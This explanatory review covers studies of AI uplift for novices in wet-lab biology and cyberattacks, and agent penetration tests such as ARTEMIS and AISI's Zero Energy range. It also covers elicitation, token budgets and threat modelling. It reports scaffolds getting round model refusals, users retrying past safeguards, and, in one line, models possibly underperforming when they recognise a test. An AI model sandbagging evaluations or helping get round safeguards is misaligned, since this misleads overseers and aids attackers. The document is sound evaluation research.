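Specialists had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the main result before it came out. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is to start. However, the groups were small enough for chance to explain the differences between them.

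### What the null result leaves open

The headline figures don't show that AI made no difference or did harm. If two more people with AI had finished, that group would have been ahead, with 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would have been or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

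The trial had so little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17.5%.

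The trial is still good evidence against the very large effect its designers had allowed for. If AI had enabled 40% of novices to finish, it would be nearly impossible for only four out of 77 to do so. But even a doubling of the completion rate could matter when the harm is rare and catastrophic.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days sooner and succeeded at it more often, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). That difference was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but AI access could have influenced who stayed, so this comparison is not fully randomized. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps came in sequence, so a few people who did well early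 would raise the figures at several later steps too.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task like these by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single summary of the trial. It suggests that AI helps somewhat, but doesn't rule out no effect.

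The same few participants seem to have done well at both cloning and virus production. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, about 2% of the control group and 3% of the AI group would have finished all the core tasks, but the actual figures were two to three times higher. We can learn little about such people from an average over novices, and they are the ones threat modelers should worry about.

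### Poor technique or poor advice?

Models at the time already beat most experts on written tests of virology, so something must have gone wrong between the model and the finished work. One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing and watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If this lack is the main barrier, better text-only models will not remove it quickly.

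The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture, even though the models could have examined photographs of their work. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). But heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

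A third explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct about as often. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent wrong advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier and report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

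Which explanation is right matters a great deal for estimating future risk. Developers are already fixing wrong advice for ordinary scientific customers, but poor technique would persist until someone finds a better way to teach good technique, perhaps with a model that watches the user work. The trial can't show how much each cause contributed to the failures, but testing the model alone would not have revealed the problems with technique at all.

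### When the user is the weak link

A trial of work done entirely on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer difficult biology questions and complete coding tasks, with or without several models from 2025. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers.

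This large effect held in seven of the eight sets of tasks. In the eighth, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and the control group scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%). An AI model adds less when the user already has the right source.

The result rests on many answers from few people. Ten people did the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the coding tasks, usually one each. The novices using AI models also beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

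The models often did better without the novices, as these scores show.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, a person who copied the best model's answers would have scored almost twice as high as the novices who used models and their own judgment. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The exception in the last row is weaker evidence for human judgment than it looks, because a few participants found questions from that exam posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early to limit the effect.

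Trusting the models blindly would not have worked as well for the laboratory novices, because the models were often wrong about molecular cloning and beginners could not tell. Whether a person improves or worsens a model's results depends on how reliable the model is at that task and whether the person can recognise its mistakes.

In one trial, Amazon's researchers measured both how good a model's help was and how it affected people. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Each participant received a page on the attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, much as an evaluator gives a model a persona prompt. Experts graded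 the plans without knowing who had used AI, and nobody carried out the plans.

The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's in between 19% (biology) and 69% (chemistry) of cases, but the plans became materially better only in the radiological domain. A test of the model's instruction alone would have flagged all four domains. Amazon's rule for "material" uplift was demanding, so it could have missed smaller effects. The improvement had to cover at least a tenth of the grading scale and be statistically significant, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Amazon says it then added safeguards and that results from a follow-up test no longer exceeded the thresholds.

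According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), two earlier planning trials, OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, found no significant advantage over the internet alone. Those trials used much weaker models. Together with the two later studies, they suggest that AI's help is easier to detect in answers to questions than in complete plans.

### RAND's two cyber studies

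Cyberattacks need no laboratory skills, so AI might help novices more with them than with laboratory work. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial from RAND, an American research organisation, to test this. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 people practice challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three chains, each representing a complete attack.

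Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this was not significant either. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so this trial, like the biology trial, had little chance of detecting an effect on the hardest work.

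AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. A simulated attacker continues without encouragement, so a model-only test can't detect an effect on motivation. If this effect is real, AI may lead more people to persist with an attack even where it does little to improve their skills.

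Refusals also slowed some participants down. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, or one in five of all the AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. Zhang and colleagues' biology novices had much less trouble, and 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. A refusal rate measured on a fixed list of prompts would not show how long real users keep trying, or whether they switch to another model.

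Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), that made the trial's results look out of date. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model write and run programs by itself. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

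| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Available by August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, from 2026 |
| How the model worked | Chatbot that answered questions | Agent that acted by itself |
| Who used it | 157 participants | RAND's researchers |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | All solved |

Newer models, agents in place of chatbots, and the absence of trial participants could each explain the improvement. The two studies cover two of the eight possible combinations of these factors. The other six matter because they would lead to different conclusions about the first trial.

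The two studies are equally consistent with two explanations. The 2025 models may already have been able to solve the challenges if run as agents. In that case, the trial understated the threat from the start, because a determined attacker could have used an agent and the participants could not. Alternatively, the 2025 models may have been unable to solve them in any software, in which case the trial was right about 2025 and newer models have since made its result out of date.

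Running the older models as agents on the same challenges would help to separate these explanations, and it would need no participants. Giving new novices the 2026 models as chatbots would show how much newer models help without agents, and giving them Claude Code would show what the user still contributes. Even then, the three changes might not have separate effects that add up. An agent may be useless with a weak model and decisive with a strong one, in which case it makes no sense to credit either alone. (The next section covers how much the surrounding software and the budget matter.)

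UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two simulated networks at several computing budgets. It can show how much better newer models perform at a given budget. But the study had no human participants, so it can't show how much of that improvement would carry over to a novice using the models.

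Sperisen and colleagues go somewhat further than their evidence when they write that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They tested no such users. Their own researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and they recognised when the software had stalled. One model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target. Still, the inference is much safer than it would have been for the chatbots, because the prompts contained so little expertise that a novice would have few chances to get them wrong.

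A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, also found that novices can gain from code they couldn't write. It observed 38 novices in 101 attempts at simple cyber tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which calculated the effect for each of the eight tasks and then combined them, also found a gain, but it was not statistically significant. Weaker performers gained most, which fits RAND's figures for novices. Some of their gain may be chance, because people who do unusually badly at one task tend to do better at the next.

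### Whose limits does the test measure?

A model-only test overstates what a novice can do with a model's help when the novice has to act on the model's output. Participants in the biology trial had to turn advice into physical work, and those in Amazon's trial had to turn good instruction into a good plan.

This objection is much weaker when an agent can do the whole job. If the user only has to state a goal and restart a stalled program, testing the agent alone is close to testing a novice who uses it. RAND's re-test is therefore relevant to novices, even though none took part. It still provides little evidence about attacks on defended systems, because nothing in the challenges responded to the attacker. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders, who could also use AI.

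Human trials tend to understate how much AI could help a motivated attacker. Participants don't have a criminal's incentives, and they stop when the session ends. In the biology trial, they could read online forums but could not post questions or email anyone for help, restrictions an attacker would not face. However, these restrictions lowered success in both groups, so they may not have reduced the difference between the groups.

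The participants' skill with AI also limits what a trial can show. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that studies confuse how well people use AI today with how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it after that practice, but a trial before release can only measure how well they use it now. The model's score when tested alone roughly indicates how much users could improve, at least on tasks where they could copy its answers.

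Errors in a human trial can make AI look more or less helpful than it is. Participants know whether they have AI, and that may make them try harder or give up sooner. If the control group is denied tools that everybody normally uses, AI will look more helpful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement, which does not always appear in trials.

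### How quickly the results age

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from the biology trial written by one of the trial's authors. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Participants received two of them partway through, including one in the final week, so the AI they had access to changed during the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

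RAND's cyber trial became outdated even faster. Claude Opus 4.6, which helped to solve the trial's challenges, came out in February 2026, three months before RAND published the trial. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete half the time has been doubling every 5.7 months, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, it would triple in the nine months between August 2025, when the trial's newest models were available, and the trial's publication.

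Results about physical work may last longer, because a new model doesn't improve anyone's manual skill. After learning the outcome of the biology trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But the same forecasters had just greatly overestimated success in the original trial, and they made the new estimates before bad advice was found to have contributed to novices' failures. Model-only tests are also moving closer to everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of real results.

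Repeating a human trial for every new model is impractical. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker model-only tests that developers run in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so a trial could include several models for little extra money. Comparing those models would also show whether people reliably achieve more with a model when its test score rises by a given amount, which a trial of one model can't establish.

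AI systems could also help prepare such trials. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested having agents attempt the tasks in a pilot, to find badly designed ones before paying human participants. But Hong and colleagues' trial lost most of its statistical power because fewer people finished than they had expected, and a pilot with agents would not have revealed that problem.

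## How much does a measured capability depend on the effort spent eliciting it?

A December 2025 study comes closer than RAND's re-test to isolating the effect of the scaffold. Researchers ran the same model in several scaffolds on one real network. Ten professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, also attacked the network.

### Ten professionals and their software rivals

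In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents and professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate step tries to filter out false or duplicate findings. They ran two versions for 16 hours each, one on GPT-5 alone and the other on a mixture of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but counted only the first ten hours.

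Each entrant's score was a sum over its findings:

S = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ)

where TCᵢ is the technical complexity of finding i and Wᵢ is a weight for its seriousness, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Entrants who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it earned less for complexity.

| Entrant | Rank | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
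| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall with nine valid findings, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. On the number of valid findings alone, it would have come third, because two professionals had 13 each. Existing scaffolds did much worse. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, outscored two professionals, and CyAgent, a research scaffold, outscored none. Three others found nothing.

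Lin and colleagues stress that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh and was wrong in almost half of its submissions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the time somebody would need to check the false reports.

The contest was also easier on intruders than a real break-in, because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. But most professional tests last one to two weeks, so ten hours may have understated what the people could do. With ten people and so few runs, small differences in rank mean little.

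### Why the same model scores differently

Refusals produced the largest difference. The scaffolds Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and scored zero, while ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals. An evaluator who tried only Claude Code would have recorded no capability in a model that helped ARTEMIS beat nine professionals.

Refusals can make a stronger model look weaker than its predecessor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure capability, evaluators therefore use helpful-only models or switch the safeguards off. These capability tests don't measure how often members of the public would get past the safeguards.

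Missing tools affect which weaknesses a simulated attacker can find. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals used such an interface to find a serious weakness that ARTEMIS missed. ARTEMIS also reported failed logins as successful, a mistake that would have been obvious to anyone looking at the screen. But the professionals' tools limited them too. Modern browsers would not load an old server's page, so the professionals gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS broke in.

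The effect of the scaffold is clearest for GPT-5, which scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. Part of the difference came from how long the agents kept working, since Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. On Cybench, a set of short, self-contained hacking challenges, GPT-5 did almost equally well in both scaffolds tested, solving 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. An evaluator who compared scaffolds only on short tasks would therefore have missed the effect.

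A better scaffold can also change which models look dangerous. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). With a cheap scaffold, other models then matched it. A threat estimate that covers only the top-ranked model may leave out several that an attacker could use just as well.

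A person can help an agent find weaknesses it missed by hinting at where to look. Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that professionals had found and the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS had missed, then asked it to look again with hints of varying detail. It found each one at least once and succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts overall. The researchers infer that it had trouble recognising where to look but could usually do the technical work. An attacker with experience or inside knowledge might supply the hint the agent needs, and a test in which the model works alone doesn't measure what it could do with that help.

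Training a model for the task can raise its measured capability more than prompting does. GPT-Red, for example, kept finding attacks after its prompted counterpart had stalled. Further work on the same model can also shift an estimate. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that AISI may slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune them for its tests.

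Finally, a model might perform below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested. Even a well-equipped evaluation would then score it too low.

### Success against budget

A model with good tools and no refusals can still fail because the evaluator stops it too soon. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use, and AISI has published the most detailed measurements of how raising that limit affects results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, two of which were cyber tasks. They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so they could plot the share of attempts that had succeeded by any given budget.

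The shape of the curve at its right-hand end shows whether the test ended too early. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope there as

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

where y is the success rate in percentage points and B is the largest budget tested. If success rises from 60% to 63% as the budget doubles to its maximum, g is about 10, so at that rate a tenfold larger budget would add about ten points. They treated anything below 1 as weak growth. On AISI's set of 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. The scores at 50 million were therefore only lower bounds on what those models could do.

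AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports successes that a smaller token budget would have hidden. Models solved about 8% of the short cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

A fixed token limit lowers measured performance most on long tasks. AISI estimates that if one task would take a skilled person ten times as long as another, an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens for it (roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1). Estimates of the longest task a model can complete are therefore particularly sensitive to the limit. The leading models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that would take a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million.

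The limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the previous year, task length grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, so each doubling took less than two-thirds as long. A developer that planned its next safety review around the low-budget trend could schedule it too late.

None of these budgets would deter a serious criminal. In AISI's December 2026 test, a typical successful run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the same price per token, 50 million would cost about $115. An evaluator might reasonably choose a small budget to represent an impatient amateur, but the cost of tokens alone doesn't justify one.

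A larger budget doesn't help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving within the usual budget. On two sets of software tasks, going beyond the highest budget in common use added only 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, and less when feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

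In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct and let them submit up to 999 answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An intruder can often tell whether a break-in worked, so the condition is fairly realistic for hacking. The cyber tasks were available only with feedback, however, so the effect of feedback on those tasks is unknown. Someone attempting laboratory work may wait days to learn that a step failed, and no one will grade their written plan. The steep gains from larger budgets on cyber tasks are therefore poor evidence that a larger budget would add as much in biology.

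### What would count as an upper limit?

A successful test proves that a model can do something under the test's conditions, but a developer arguing that a model is safe needs a limit on what it could do under untested conditions. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, distinguishes two versions of this problem.

"Human-bounding" elicitation estimates how much a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, retraining it or building a scaffold around it. The developer has a red team try this and assumes that the adversary can't do better. This works if the red team is at least as capable as the adversary, which Redwood judges mainly by comparing their labour and skill. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to use a model and be individually more skilled.

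The limit also holds only while the conditions stay the same. Once someone publishes a better scaffold, the developer has to repeat the test with it. A developer that keeps the model on its own secure servers can do this and react if the results are worse. If the developer has published the weights, its red team would instead have to anticipate the work of "the entirety of the ML research community", which Redwood considers unrealistic.

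Even a large, skilled red team may underestimate a model if it hasn't tried the kinds of set-up that an adversary might use, with a comparable budget. For example, a large team of experts that tested GPT-5 only in Codex would have badly underestimated what the model could do in ARTEMIS. It is hard to establish that a red team's set-ups and budget are comparable when the adversary is a government, because the developer may not know the government's resources and methods.

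"Generalization-bounding" elicitation addresses the risk that some input in ordinary use might unlock dangerous performance that never appeared in testing, even if no user was trying to cause it. As a stand-in, the developer prompts or trains another version of the model to perform as dangerously as the original might in use.

Training can establish this second limit only if whatever holds the model back in the test also appears during training, the training rewards better performance, and the training removes the restraint. A general reluctance to do harmful tasks probably meets these conditions, because a developer can include some of those tasks in the training. But the reward may be faulty if people can't recognise the model's best work or produce equally good examples, and this problem grows as models become more capable than the experts who grade them. Redwood calls the effectiveness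 of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and evidence that a red team is more skilled than criminals doesn't answer it.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

The errors described so far make a threat look smaller than it is. Test conditions can also make it look larger, and the most demanding public cyber test so far contains both kinds of error. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that AISI had designed to be hard. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

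The models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's systems (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
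| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to withstand attack for much longer. The models formed hypotheses about the systems they found, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

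Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that AISI disclosed. They bias the estimate in different directions.

| Condition | Likely effect on the threat estimate |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Too high for ordinary users of the public model |
| Automated protection, but no human or AI responders | Too high |
| Some Windows protections off, for technical reasons | Too high |
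| Misconfigured router that exposed protected systems | Too high |
| No real users or accumulated old systems | Probably too low for many companies |
| No human guiding the model | Too low for a skilled attacker |
| Room for better scaffolds and larger budgets | Too low |

The router mistake let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the externally facing machines. The test therefore shows what they could do from a better starting position than AISI intended, but not whether they would have reached it themselves. The mistake doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. The improvement between generations is much better established than the risk to any particular company.

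The absence of responders probably has a larger effect. Zero Energy ran automated protection, so its attackers needed some ability to avoid detection, but no person or AI system investigated what they did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security evaluation company Irregular, describes separate tests of individual hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evading detection the two scored 52% and 51%. Zero Energy therefore mainly tested skills that had improved and gave little weight to evasion, which had barely changed.

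Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that succeeds on Zero Energy can break into any well-defended network.

Alert defenders would probably also make extra time less useful to an attacker than it appears in budget curves from passive networks. A model on a passive network can spend hours on failed experiments and lose only the price of the tokens, but on a monitored network each failure gives someone another chance to notice the intruder and shut it out. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run would have given a security team more than 15 hours to do so. The curves remain a good guide to the many organisations where nobody is watching.

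## Can models stand in for experts in estimating threats?

A test such as Zero Energy measures what a model can do to one network. Estimating the harm that could follow also requires information that no such test provides, such as which other routes attackers might take, how many attackers there are and how often they try. Evaluators usually ask experts for this, and some now have models act as the experts. The work involves listing the ways an attack might go and putting numbers on them. Any route left off the list is also left out of the numbers, which amounts to assuming that nobody will take it.

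### Listing the routes

Security analysts often record possible routes in an attack tree, a diagram that starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the steps that could achieve it. An attack-defence tree adds the countermeasures. Marín-Caballero, Betancourt Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Adversary Behavior in DevSecOps Scenarios through Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 and QwQ-32B, a small open model, draw such trees for an imaginary defence ministry's supply system. An analyst told each model what the system consisted of and what the attacker wanted, and could also supply a published description of an attack. The researchers then graded the trees by averaging three percentages:

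tree score = (known techniques + correct order + usable detail) ÷ 3

"Known techniques" is the share of attack steps that match an appropriate entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. "Usable detail" is the share of commands, inputs and expected results that the model filled in for the steps.

| | QwQ-32B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known techniques | 22.2% (4 of 18 steps) | 11.1% (1 of 9 steps) |
| Correct order | 100% | 100% |
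| Usable detail | 92.6% | 74.1% |
| Tree score | 71.6% | 61.7% |

Both models did badly on the measure closest to realism, which is hard to see from the average. A tree with perfect order and detail would average 67% even if none of its steps matched anything attackers are known to do. More importantly, leaving out a route doesn't lower a tree's score on any of the three measures. The researchers carried out one branch in a test environment and it worked, so that route was feasible. But they did not have human analysts draw trees for the same system, so the study can't show how much the models missed.

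*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) compares attack trees from DefenseWeaver, a model-based system, with trees that human experts drew independently for the same six systems, four of them car components. DefenseWeaver's trees scored 105% higher for novelty, 44% higher for how well they fitted the actual system and 41% higher for detail. They did at least as well as the human trees on every dimension in all six cases. These scores don't establish the paper's conclusion that DefenseWeaver covers potential threats more completely, because a tree can contain many unusual routes and still lack one that every expert drew. Measuring coverage would mean counting how many of the experts' routes the software also found, as Balassone and colleagues did for the techniques of real hacking groups.

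There is better evidence that software can find attack routes missing from a human list. *SynAT* (2026) describes a system that builds attack trees from online security posts. Huawei accepted 84% of the system's trees into its knowledge base, which grew by 42%, so the existing list evidently had large gaps. But the system filled them from what people had already written, so its success is little evidence that software can find attacks nobody has discussed.

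Models also seem fairly good at describing an attack afterwards. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares models' diagrams of completed security exercises with those drawn by human experts. For one exercise, GPT-4o's diagram was too simple, while o3's and Grok 4's included all the essential information. Predicting what an attacker will do next is harder, because there is no record to summarise.

Models can produce long lists of threats. ThreatForest, a system from Amazon Web Services, reads an application's source code and generates an average of 12 threats with 240 attack steps. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) had a panel of models grade the threats, attack trees and countermeasures, which scored between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. Only 29% of the matches between steps and known techniques were defensible, mostly because of the separate tool that did the matching. When a language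 model did it instead, the figure rose to 63%.

Models tend to grade leniently and to favour their own output, so Leo and colleagues added a checker that could only lower scores. The checker makes the grades more credible for steps that appear in the trees. It does much less about omissions, because a tree loses no marks for leaving out a route unfamiliar to the graders.

### Four factors

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, considered building its cyber risk models from attack trees and decided against it. A tree drawn for one network may not fit others, and filling it with numbers would take more estimates than experts could supply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* instead sets out nine broad scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one, the expected yearly damage is a product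 of four factors:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

SaferAI keeps the number of attackers separate from the number of attempts because AI could raise either, by drawing in new criminals or by letting existing ones do more. The probability of success is itself a product. An attack has several necessary steps, such as getting in and spreading through the network, and the attacker must succeed at all of them:

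P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance of completing a step given success at the previous ones. Harm is measured in US dollars.

The researchers first estimated every factor for attacks made without AI, mostly from older crime data, and then asked how it would change if attackers had a model of a given ability. They defined ability by the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests. A typical question was how likely a particular kind of attacker would be to complete a specific step against a given target with the model's help.

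This structure handles familiar attacks better than new ones. SaferAI chose scenarios partly because such attacks had been common. An attack that nobody attempts today has a baseline of zero, so multiplying it by any uplift gives an estimate of zero. SaferAI acknowledges that entirely new attacks would need a different method.

### Nine experts and five personas

To get the numbers, SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, learn what the others think and then estimate again. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain that they rely on expert judgment because historical data is so scarce. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI invited agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI ability, they wrote down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were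 that the true value lay between those two. They then met online to discuss their reasons, led by experienced forecasters, and made their final estimates.

The nine experts completed one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

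For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five simulated experts, all Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each had a persona with a different professional background and a prompt that led it through the task step by step. They made only one round of estimates, because a second round in early experiments had not noticeably improved the results. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly with those of the nine people.

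The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger, and the gap widened as the AI being assessed became able to solve harder tasks.

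Moderate errors in the factors can produce a large error in the total because the factors are multiplied together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 groups each attack 300 companies a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success does $60,000 of damage. The total is $10.8 million. Now suppose an estimator gets the probability exactly right but understates each of the other three factors by a third:

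20 × 200 × 0.02 × $40,000 = $3.2 million

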